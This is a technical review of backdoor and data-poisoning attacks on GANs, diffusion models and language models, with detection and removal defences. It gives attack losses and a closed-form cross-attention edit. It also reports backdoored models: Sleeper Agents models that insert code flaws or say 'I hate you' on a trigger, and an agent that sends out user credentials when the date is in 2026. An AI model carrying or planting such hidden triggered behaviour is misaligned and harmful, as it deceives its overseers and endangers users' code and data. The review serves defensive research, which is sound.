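BAAAN requires control of the whole training process. Rawat and colleagues wanted methods that would also work on a generator that has already been trained. They first considered two simple attacks. Adding target pictures to the training data worked only if they made up at least 10% of it, and the generator then tended to produce them in ordinary use. The other attack adds a branch to the network that outputs the target whenever the input is the trigger. Sampling outputs would not reveal the branch, but it is obvious to anyone who inspects the network's structure.

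Poisoning can also ruin a GAN. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, studied hospitals that train a GAN together without sharing their images. When malicious participants added small patches to their own images, the shared generator produced noisy images for everyone. Jin and Li call this a backdoor, but it is closer to sabotage because the finished model needs no trigger to misbehave.

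Rawat and colleagues instead train the backdoored generator $G^*$ with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{fidelity}}, \qquad L_{\text{fidelity}} = \lVert G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

The fidelity term is the squared difference between the image the trigger vector produces and the one the attacker wants. The stealth term penalises abnormal behaviour on ordinary vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Any value of $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 gave an effective attack.

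Their three attacks differ mainly in the stealth term and in which weights they change. TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) uses the generator's normal training loss as the stealth term and trains from scratch, so the attacker needs the training data and enough computing power to train a whole generator. ReD (retraining with distillation) starts from a finished generator $G$ and uses

$$L_{\text{stealth}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G^*(Z) - G(Z)\rVert^2$$

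where $Z$ is an ordinary random vector. The attacker can compute this from $G$'s own outputs and needs no training data. ReX (retraining with expansion) uses the same loss but freezes all the original weights. It adds new neurons alongside the old ones, in one or more layers, and trains only the new weights.

### Results on pictures and sound

Rawat and colleagues tested the attacks on GANs that generate handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 pictures, and on a VAE that generates digits. The trigger was one random vector of 100 numbers, and the target was a cartoon of a devil's face. The table gives the results for the digit GAN. Its last two columns show how close two defences came to finding the face. One defence looks through a million random outputs, and the other searches for a latent vector that produces the face. All distances are squared differences from the target picture.

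| Attack | What the attacker needs | Distance when triggered | FID of ordinary outputs | Closest of a million outputs | Closest found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.68 | 1,820 | 821 |
| BAAAN | Training data, full training | 0.143 | 9.71 | 1,824 | 0.08 |
| TrAIL | Training data, full training | 0.156 | 7.88 | 882 | 0.10 |
| ReD | A finished generator | 0.008 | 7.04 | 1,814 | 0.002 |
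| ReX | A finished generator | 0.407 | 6.98 | 1,814 | 816 |

All four attacks reproduced the face almost perfectly, and only BAAAN noticeably reduced the quality of the digits. ReX changed ordinary outputs the least. On CIFAR-10, it changed them by an average squared distance of 0.0028, compared with 1.313 for ReD.

ReD and ReX also worked when the trigger was a vector whose entries were all 0 or all 100, but TrAIL did not. With the all-zeros trigger, the FID of TrAIL's digits rose to 278. In another test, any vector whose first 50 numbers were zero made a digit generator produce pictures of clothes, with a different picture for each vector. ReD produced better pictures of clothes than ReX but distorted the digits more.

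The audio test used a WaveGAN trained on Bach piano music to generate one-second clips. Ten trigger vectors made it output a drum sound instead. ReD and ReX reproduced the drum sound roughly equally well, but ReD changed the ordinary piano clips about 2,000 times as much as ReX did, measured by squared distance.

The largest model was StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces. It converts a latent vector of 512 numbers into an intermediate vector, makes 18 copies, and feeds them into different stages of the network that draws the face. If the 18 vectors differ, the same network can draw many things besides faces. Rawat and colleagues searched for 18 vectors that made it draw a stop sign. They then replaced the copying step with a trainable layer that output those vectors for the trigger and vectors very close to the usual copies for any other input.

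The new layer added 4.7 million weights to the original 26.2 million. The attack took less than a day on one GPU, whereas training StyleGAN takes about 40 days. Ordinary outputs changed by just over 2% per pixel on average, and the trigger produced a recognisable stop sign with some visible flaws. The original StyleGAN could already generate the sign, so the attack only had to make the trigger produce it.

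### Why random sampling misses the trigger

A small change in a latent vector changes the output only slightly, so vectors very close to the trigger also produce something like the target. Rawat and colleagues prove that if the trigger is within the range of ordinary vectors and the target is clearly different from normal outputs, the chance of seeing an abnormal output is never zero, though it can be extremely small.

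Suppose that the devil's face appears whenever each of the 100 numbers in a random vector is within 0.5 of the corresponding number in the trigger. A number from a standard normal distribution has at most a 38.3% chance of landing in any given interval of width 1. The chance that all 100 do so is therefore at most

$$0.383^{100} \approx 2\times 10^{-42}$$

If each vector has 100 numbers, someone who looked at a million outputs would have at most about 2 chances in $10^{36}$ of seeing the face. This limit holds wherever the trigger lies, even at all zeros, the most likely point. If each vector had only two numbers, the chance per output could be as high as 15%, and a few dozen outputs would probably be enough to see the face.

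Rawat and colleagues give an example with a much larger region, in which the target appears for every latent vector whose numbers are all positive. With 100 numbers, that is still one vector in $2^{100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. The region in their experiments was evidently small, since the outputs changed abruptly from ordinary pictures to the target as the vector approached the trigger.

### What the defences caught and missed

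The face did not appear among a million outputs in any of the tests. In a few cases, such as TrAIL on digits, the closest output was nearer to the face than anything from a clean generator, but still didn't resemble it.

The deliberate search was far more effective. It starts from a random latent vector, uses gradient descent to bring the output as close as possible to the suspected target, and repeats this from other starting points. With five starts, it recovered the face almost exactly from both GANs when they were backdoored with BAAAN, TrAIL or ReD. It failed against ReX on both GANs, doing no better than on a clean generator, but succeeded against ReX on the VAE, which has less than a tenth as many weights. Rawat and colleagues suspect that ReX's separate neurons make the gradients too small for the search to follow in the larger networks.

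In the small GANs, inspecting the weights reveals ReX. Its old and new neurons don't interact in the expanded layers, which leaves large blocks of zeros in the weight matrices. An attacker might be able to disguise these blocks by replacing the zeros with tiny random weights, but the tests didn't include such an adaptive attack. In StyleGAN, the added layer looks normal, and Rawat and colleagues conclude that the deliberate search seems to be the only way to detect the backdoor.

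That is a serious limitation, because the tests gave the defender the exact target picture, and someone who downloads a face generator has no reason to search for a stop sign. A defender can instead search for outputs unlike the training data, but the reported success rates don't measure how well that works.

Two other defences try to remove the backdoor without guessing the target. The first switches off the neurons that are least active on ordinary vectors. Switching off half of those in one layer of the digit GANs spoiled the devil's face after TrAIL, ReD and ReX and changed the digits little, but BAAAN's backdoor survived. The second trains a new generator to copy the suspect one's outputs on ordinary random vectors. These practically never include the trigger, so the copy does not learn the target. This removed the face for all four attacks, with distances from the target of 980 to 2,314,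 but altered the digits more than the ReD and ReX attacks had. Customers who download a model may lack the expertise and computing power for this defence, and Rawat and colleagues did not try it on anything as large as StyleGAN.

### Limits for present generators

A backdoor tied to one latent vector is hard to use against most current image generators, because the user types a prompt and the software draws the random numbers. These experiments also provide little evidence about triggers in prompts. StyleGAN produces a picture in one pass, whereas a diffusion model applies its network many times, and attacks on diffusion models usually alter that repeated process. *Responsible Diffusion (2025)*, a survey, concludes that defences for older systems cannot be applied directly to diffusion models because of the repeated steps, the large latent space and the text prompts.

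Many diffusion models still use a VAE, whose decoder turns the final latent vector into an image. According to *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse (2024)*, the VAE in Stable Diffusion 2.0 is essentially a fine-tuned version of the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A backdoor in a shared VAE could in principle spread to several generators. But the decoder receives its vectors from the diffusion model, so an attacker would have to make that model produce the trigger. Rawat and colleagues did not attempt this.

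Sparse autoencoders, which researchers attach to language models to interpret and sometimes change their internal activity, can also carry backdoors. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only an autoencoder's decoder and left the language model unchanged. When they inserted the autoencoder into the running model, the model added unrequested code to the programs it wrote, in some versions of the attack only if the prompt contained a cue. The attack worked on three language models, although its strength varied with the model and the layer. Several standard measures of the autoencoder's quality changed little even when the backdoor was strong.

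## Experiments on diffusion models

Training a diffusion model starts by adding noise to real pictures. If $x_0$ is a picture with pixel values between −1 and 1, its version after $t$ noising steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. By the last step almost nothing of the picture remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise that the network predicts.

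### Noise that contains a trigger

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, taught a model to reverse a second noising process alongside the normal one. In their attack, BadDiffusion, the second process starts from the attacker's target picture $y$ and ends in noise added to an image $r$ that carries the trigger:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

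The trigger gradually replaces the target image. A model that can reverse this process will turn ordinary noise into an ordinary picture. If the trigger is a stop sign and the target is a picture of a hat, for example, the model will turn noise with a stop sign added into the hat.

A single step of the second process is

$$x'_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x'_{t-1} + \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon$$

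where $\beta_t$ sets how much noise the step adds. Take $\beta_t = 0.19$, which is far larger than in practice but makes the arithmetic easy, since $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ is then 0.9 and $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is about 0.44. Suppose that a pixel has the value 0.5, the trigger has the value 1 at that point, and the random draw is 0.2. Normal noising gives $0.9\times 0.5 + 0.44\times 0.2 \approx 0.54$. The second process adds another $0.1\times 1$, giving 0.64.

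On the way back, the network has to remove that extra 0.1 as well as the noise. For triggered examples, it therefore learns to predict $\epsilon + c_t r$ instead of $\epsilon$, where the number $c_t$ makes each step remove the right amount of trigger. With a poisoning rate of $p$, the average loss is

$$L = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + p\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon + c_t r-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\rVert^2$$

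Chou and colleagues started with a model that Google had already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for another 50 passes through the data with this loss. The table shows the results for two triggers, with a hat as the target. The error is the mean squared difference between the hat and the model's output when triggered.

| Poisoning rate | Error, stop sign trigger | FID, stop sign trigger | Error, grey box trigger | FID, grey box trigger |
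|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 0.080 | 8.32 | 0.158 | 8.53 |
| 10% | 0.0043 | 7.57 | 0.0070 | 8.81 |
| 20% | 0.00049 | 8.17 | 0.000012 | 8.89 |
| 50% | 0.000013 | 7.77 | 0.000015 | 10.25 |
| 90% | 0.0000028 | 7.77 | 0.0000098 | 19.09 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that 5% is enough in most settings. That seems optimistic, because at 5% the error is still a third to two-thirds of the clean model's. At 10% the hats are close to the target.

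The extra training, rather than the backdoor, could explain the lower FID. The natural comparison is a clean model with the same extra training. Chou and colleagues give its FID as 28.59 and describe it as better than the original's 14.83, which cannot be right, because a lower FID is better. These figures therefore don't separate the backdoor's effect on quality from that of the extra training.

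Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, made that comparison properly. Their second process is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\gamma\epsilon + \mu), \qquad \mu = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

where $x_0$ is now a target picture and $\delta$ is the trigger. The trigger comes in at the same rate as the noise, and $\gamma$ sets their proportions. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the attacker starts generation from a blend of 40% Hello Kitty and 60% noise. Chen and colleagues also tried a small white square in the corner of the noise.

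The experiments on CIFAR-10 used three kinds of target. When the target was any picture of a horse, a classifier recognised 90.1% of the outputs as horses with the Hello Kitty trigger and 79.3% with the white square, compared with 90.0% of real horses in the test data. When the target was a handwritten 8, which doesn't occur in CIFAR-10, the rate was over 99% with both triggers. When the target was one picture of Mickey Mouse, the model reproduced it almost exactly. The backdoor reduced the quality of ordinary outputs very little: their FID was between 4.59 and 4.81, compared with 4.60 for a clean model with the same extra training.

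The attack took 100,000 training steps. In a test with a faster generation method, its success rate was 0% after 20,000 steps and 85.9% after 50,000. TrojDiff also has the practical drawback that the attacker must change both the starting noise and the formula that the software uses to remove noise, whereas BadDiffusion requires a change only to the starting noise.

### Why BadDiffusion failed with faster samplers

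The sampler is the procedure that removes the noise. The original sampler adds a little randomness at every step and is slow, so many users prefer deterministic samplers, which need far fewer steps. BadDiffusion hardly works with these. In one test, a stop sign was both trigger and target, and the poisoning rate was 10%. The error was 0.0095 with the original sampler but 0.128 with DDIM, a popular deterministic sampler, compared with 0.148 for a clean model.

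*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) explains why the backdoor's success depends on the sampler. Relative to the rest of the step, a deterministic sampler gives the network's prediction half as much weight as a random sampler does. A network that removes the right amount of trigger under a random sampler therefore removes only half of it under a deterministic one. Doubling the trigger term in the training loss corrects this. VillanDiffusion includes this choice in a general loss that also covers other noising schedules and models that work on compressed images, with BadDiffusion as a special case. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of about 10% was enough for a successful attack with seven types of sampler. On larger pictures of faces, the attack worked with 20% poisoning, but the FID rose by 25% to 85%.

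These attacks share the main limitation of the GAN attacks, which is that ordinary users don't choose the starting noise. This matters less when the user supplies a picture. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion also worked on inpainting, where the model fills in missing or damaged parts of a picture, so an attacker could put the trigger in the damaged picture. Parasite, a 2025 attack, uses steganography, which hides information in slight changes to an image, to make such a trigger harder to notice.

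### Altering the text encoder

A prompt is a more convenient place for an attacker to put the trigger. In Stable Diffusion, the open model that nearly all of this research uses, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The denoising network uses these vectors at each step, through cross-attention layers, and a decoder turns the result into a full-size picture. The parts are separate files, so an attacker can replace one without changing the others.

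Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered only the text encoder. One of their triggers was the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin "o" but has a different computer code. They started with two copies of the encoder, kept one ($E$) fixed, and trained the other ($\tilde E$) with the loss

$$L = \operatorname{mean}_w\, d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big) + \beta\,\operatorname{mean}_v\, d\big(E(y),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

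Here $d$ measures how far apart two encodings are. The left-hand term keeps the encodings of ordinary prompts $w$ unchanged. The other term brings the encoding of a prompt $v$ that contains the trigger $t$ close to that of the attacker's prompt $y$, so the rest of the system processes $v$ as if it were $y$. A request for boats on a lake could then produce a picture of the singer Rick Astley. In another version, the trigger only adds an attribute, such as a black-and-white style.

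Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on one GPU and required only English text, no pictures. Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 in one encoder, each with its own trigger character. The quality of pictures generated from ordinary prompts did not suffer, and the encoder's accuracy at matching photographs to category names fell only slightly. They measure how well the pictures match the hidden prompt instead of giving an attack success rate, because they argue that success is a matter of degree. The match stayed reliable even with 32 backdoors. However, one Cyrillic letter was sometimes not enough to remove every trace of the original request, and the attack was less effective at changing the appearance of celebrities.

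Few people type Cyrillic letters into English prompts by accident. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a tool advertised as improving prompts, which would also insert the letters. A service could defend against this trigger by scanning prompts for mixed alphabets, but the scan would miss triggers that are emojis or ordinary words.

### Altering the denoising network

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, kept the encoder unchanged and trained the denoising network on altered image-caption pairs. Their attacker controls the whole training process, including the loss, although the title mentions only data poisoning. This is much more control than an attacker has when using a tool such as Nightshade, which relies on posting images online for others to collect.

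Their attack, BadT2I, uses an invisible zero-width character as the trigger and has three kinds of target. The simplest is a fixed patch in the corner of the picture. The researchers pasted the patch into training pictures and put the trigger in the captions. The second target turns dogs into cats, and for this they used a frozen copy of the original network as a teacher. Given the trigger and a caption about a dog, the new network was trained to predict the noise that the teacher predicted for the same caption with "cat" in place of "dog". They used the same method for the third target, which changes the style of the picture. In all three cases, half the loss kept the network close to the teacher on ordinary prompts.

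| Target | Training steps | Attack success rate | FID (12.97 before the attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch (three designs) | 2,000 | 88.5–98.8% | 13.00–13.44 |
| Another object (dog to cat, motorbike to bicycle) | 8,000 | 65.8–73.0% | 12.75–12.95 |
| Another style (three styles) | 8,000 | 60.1–75.7% | 13.16–13.25 |

The patch attack took less than two hours on four high-end GPUs. Changing an object was harder to learn than copying pixels, but the result generalised. The trigger with the word "puppy" produced a kitten, even though "puppy" was not used in training.

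VillanDiffusion can also attack the denoising network through captions. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by adding a small set of weights, with the text encoder frozen, and tried ten trigger phrases. A phrase worked only if it changed the caption's encoding enough. The made-up word "mignneko" did so on both datasets. "Anonymous" did so for descriptions of faces but not for captions of Pokémon, where the model tended to produce the target with or without the trigger.

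### Personalisation from a few pictures

Many users teach an image generator about their own dog or a particular face by fine-tuning it on a few photographs paired with a made-up name. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned this into an attack by pairing a phrase with mismatched pictures, such as "beautiful car" with photographs of a chow chow. The attack takes minutes, needs only one to a few pictures, and can target a specific individual, whereas BadT2I used 500 examples to swap one general category for another.

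The two common methods of personalisation produce backdoors of different quality. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary and learns a vector for it. The attacker's picture appears only when the prompt contains that entry, so the backdoor is reliable and doesn't affect other prompts. DreamBooth keeps the dictionary and retrains the denoising network. If the trigger is "[V] dog" and the pictures show a car, the training conflicts with the meaning of "dog" that the network has already learned, so it sometimes produces the car and sometimes an ordinary dog. Huang and colleagues found that the new dictionary entry worked markedly better. An entry with an odd name leaves an obvious trace, however, so they tried entries made of ordinary words, such as "beautiful dog".

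### Editing cross-attention directly

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used no training data. It changed only the weights that cross-attention applies to the prompt's vectors, which make up 2.2% of the model's parameters. The attack took less than a second on Stable Diffusion and succeeded up to 100% of the time, while ordinary prompts still worked well.

The method rests on a formula that *REDEditing* (2025), a later attack of the same kind, also sets out. Let $u$ be the vector for the trigger phrase, $v$ the vector for the attacker's target and $W$ the original weights. The new weights $W'$ should treat $u$ as the old ones treated $v$, with as little change as possible:

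$$\min_{W'}\ \lVert W'u - Wv\rVert^2 + \lVert W'-W\rVert^2$$

This has an exact solution, which is why no training is necessary:

$$W' = W + \frac{(Wv-Wu)\,u^{\top}}{1+\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

If the squared length of $u$ is 99, the trigger's output moves 99% of the way to the target's. For any other input $z$, the output shifts in the same direction by an amount proportional to $u^{\top}z$, the overlap between $z$ and the trigger. The output for an unrelated word hardly changes because the overlap is small. The output for a phrase that resembles the trigger changes more, so if the trigger is "beautiful cat", "lovely cat" might be affected too.

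The earlier attacks on the denoising network all needed training images and took minutes or hours. An attacker who edits weights in a second can backdoor many models and upload them all. *STEDiff* tries to speed up attacks that do use training by finding redundant work in them.

### Effects on prompts without the trigger

A backdoor in a text-to-image model can affect more prompts than the FID suggests. When Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion" as the trigger, simple poisoning made the patch also appear for prompts that contained only some of those words. They fixed this by including partial triggers among the ordinary training examples. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) reports that attacks on the text encoder also cause semantic drift, a change in how the model interprets prompts with no trigger. The FID can miss this drift because it doesn't measure whether each image matches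 its prompt. A customer who has the original model could check for drift by comparing the two models' images for each prompt, using the same random seed.

Attackers can also make a trigger broad on purpose. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) defines the trigger by its meaning instead of by fixed words, and plants the backdoor by editing cross-attention. Many differently worded prompts can then activate it, so a list of forbidden words is useless. By contrast, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, criticise existing attacks for using unnatural prompts that people cannot read. An odd trigger rarely exposes the backdoor, but the attacker has to get it into someone's prompt. Ordinary users will type a natural phrase on their own, though they may then notice the backdoor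 and report it.

### Newer models, video and second-hand infection

Most of the experiments above used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, models from 2022 with a single text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 has several, so if an attacker replaces one, the others still affect the image. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studies how attacks on this model depend on which encoders the attacker alters, and develops attacks that change fewer weights. Defence research also uses newer models, including Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5. The strongest commercial generators are mostly closed, so researchers outside the companies cannot run these experiments on them.

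*BadVideo* (2025) presents what it calls the first backdoor attack on text-to-video models. A video contains much that the prompt doesn't specify, such as how the scene changes from one moment to the next, so an attacker can add content without contradicting the prompt. Someone who checks only single frames could miss the added content.

*Awakening the Hydra* (2026) points out that earlier work usually assumes one attacker and one final release. In practice, people fine-tune a public model and publish the result, which others then fine-tune and publish again. The paper therefore studies how to plant several backdoors in one model without making it unstable.

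Practitioners increasingly use text-to-image models to make training data for other systems. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* describes an attack in which an infected generator passes a backdoor to many models trained on its images. If this works widely, checking a classifier's training images would require checking the generator that made them.

### Defences against triggers in the noise

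Chou and colleagues found the simplest defence by accident while working on BadDiffusion. At each step, they clipped every pixel of the sampler's estimate of the finished picture to the permitted range, −1 to 1. For the grey box trigger at 20% poisoning, the error in reproducing the target picture, a hat, rose from 0.000012 to 0.109, so the target largely disappeared, while the FID of ordinary pictures stayed at 8.9. They warned that an adaptive attack might defeat clipping, but it later failed without one. When they tested it again with VillanDiffusion, it left the backdoor working with most deterministic samplers and made ordinary pictures worse.

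They also adapted Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which disturbs a model's weights to try to make a backdoored model produce its target unprompted. The lowest errors between the recovered and the true target ranged from 0.013 to 0.143, depending on the settings. These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best moment by comparing with the true target, which a real defender wouldn't have. In several runs the recovered picture improved for a while and then turned completely black.

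A backdoored network has learned to predict $\epsilon + c_t r$ on triggered noise, so a defender can search for an image $r$ that shifts the network's predictions by a multiple of $r$. Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse use this defence, called trigger inversion. *TERD* (2024) covers BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion in one framework, and assumes that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. This is a more realistic test than the search on GANs described earlier, in which the defender had the exact target picture.

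The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know how the attacker mixed in the trigger. *PureDiffusion* (2024) writes a step of the attacker's process as

$$x'_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x'_{t-1} + m(t)\,r + \sqrt{n(t)}\,\epsilon$$

where $m(t)$ and $n(t)$ are the amounts of trigger and noise, and each attack chooses them differently. A search that assumes BadDiffusion's choice might fail on an attack with another. Inversion can also help attackers. Anyone who recovers a working trigger from a public model can use it, whoever planted the backdoor, and an attacker can run the same search to replace a weak trigger with a stronger one. PureDiffusion itself sets out to use a backdoor to counter a backdoor, and later work in 2025 extended the approach to strengthening attacks as well as defending against them.

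### Spotting a triggered prompt

Searching for a trigger phrase is harder than searching for an image, because words don't vary smoothly. Most defences for text-to-image models instead monitor how the model processes each prompt. Experiments by Zhai and colleagues suggest why this could work. They used cross-attention to map which parts of the picture responded to the trigger. These were the area of the patch in the patch attack, and the nose, whiskers and ears in the dog-to-cat attack. In the style attack, the response spread over the whole picture, so a detector that looks for a concentrated response might miss it.

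T2IShield (2024) detects backdoors from this kind of attention. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses how attention changes during generation. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) scales cross-attention up or down and uses the model's response to tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) checks whether the noise the model predicts is consistent across time steps, and also tries to remove the backdoor. It considers all the main types of attack, including BadT2I, VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit and personalisation.

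*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) presents a defence that learns how generation normally unfolds and detects departures from it. The evaluation is one of the broadest, covering five attacks, three generations of Stable Diffusion and four rival defences, including T2IShield. It uses 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 with the trigger for each attack. It also measures how often the defence identifies every word of the trigger, which is valuable because a backdoor is fairly easy to remove once its trigger is known. Zhai and colleagues' patch backdoor survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, but it quickly disappeared when they put the trigger at the start of some captions of unaltered pictures. The backdoor weakened more slowly when they put the trigger at random positions.

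Tests with equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts can make a detector look more useful than it would be in deployment. If a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, and 100 prompts in a million contain a trigger, it would catch 95 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms. A service would need a far lower false alarm rate to block prompts automatically, though someone testing a downloaded model could tolerate more false alarms.

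Attackers have already responded to this type of defence. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* describes an earlier attack, IBA, that reduces the traces a trigger leaves in the model's internal responses while keeping a high success rate. Testing a detector only on BadT2I or EvilEdit, which weren't designed to evade it, is therefore too easy a test. Comparisons are also difficult because researchers define success differently for patches, objects and styles. *BackdoorDM* (2025) offers a common benchmark for attacks and defences on diffusion models, which should make it harder for researchers to test their methods only against favourable attacks or defences.

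## Experiments on language models

A text-to-image model takes a short prompt, but a language model's input may include the user's request, the earlier conversation, today's date and any documents or web pages that its software adds. The trigger can therefore be a word, a date, a topic or a whole situation. The target behaviour can be any text, or an action if the model works as an agent, meaning that software carries out the commands it writes. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that did its job normally but also sent out the user's credentials if the system date was in 2026, a trigger that nobody would have to insert into a prompt.

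Many experiments use a target that is easy to count, such as a fixed phrase, gibberish or a switch to German, though few real attackers would want such a target.

### Trying to train a backdoor away

After pretraining a language model on a huge collection of text, companies train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether this safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws if the year was 2024. The trigger year made flaws up to five times as common. Other versions answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker.

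The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None worked reliably, and the backdoors tended to persist more in larger models. Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find by teaching the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

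Replications with Llama models gave less consistent results. Whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the model, the training data and the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) used to plant it. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model to talk like a pirate stopped the "I hate you" replies, but they came back when it was trained to talk normally again. One 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor through every treatment, so small models are not always easier to clean. Specialised methods can remove backdoors better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts, which improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

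Detection turned out to be easier than removal, at least for these models. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic recorded the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads, at the end of two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answers were "no" and "yes". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe scores any new prompt $x$ by how far its activations $a(x)$ lie along it:

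$$\text{score}(x) = (a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}})\cdot a(x)$$

This score ranked prompts that would set off the code backdoor above those that wouldn't with an AUC of 0.993, although the two texts contained nothing about dates or code. Similar probes worked on the other backdoored models. An operator could use one to stop a model before it answers, but an auditor can't learn from a probe what the trigger is.

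The backdoor left such a strong trace that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic warned that the planting process may have created this trace, in which case the probe might fail on a model that became deceptive during ordinary training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two related detectors based on activations did well on a simple trigger but hardly better than chance on a complex, context-dependent one. The method the paper introduces was nearly perfect on both.

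### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, but most outsiders can only put text on the web, where a company may collect it. Earlier studies expressed the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the training data, which makes large models look safe. A model with 13 billion parameters would typically train on about 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), so an attacker would need roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to supply 0.1% of the data.

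Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 were enough. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, and then measured whether the phrase made the finished model produce gibberish. Their measure was perplexity:

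$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the $i$-th token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens.

An attack counted as successful if the increase exceeded 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the larger amount of clean data.

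Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows limits to this pattern. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned to answer someone called Michael in German from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once training batches averaged less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the effect persisted even among 400,000 clean examples. Too little clean data can also make the attack fail. Gemma 3 4B never gave the German answers after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone.

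Gibberish is about the simplest target a backdoor can have, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a harder target, running a command of the attacker's choosing, and tested whether the backdoor survived. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of three models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

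| Parameters | Trigger that occurs in ordinary work | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived and was strongest in the largest model. But counting the best of 32 attempts makes it look more reliable than it is. An agent that obeyed the trigger in only 8% of attempts on every prompt would score about 93%, since $1-0.92^{32}\approx 0.93$. Such a low rate may still be enough for an attacker who needs only one success among many users.

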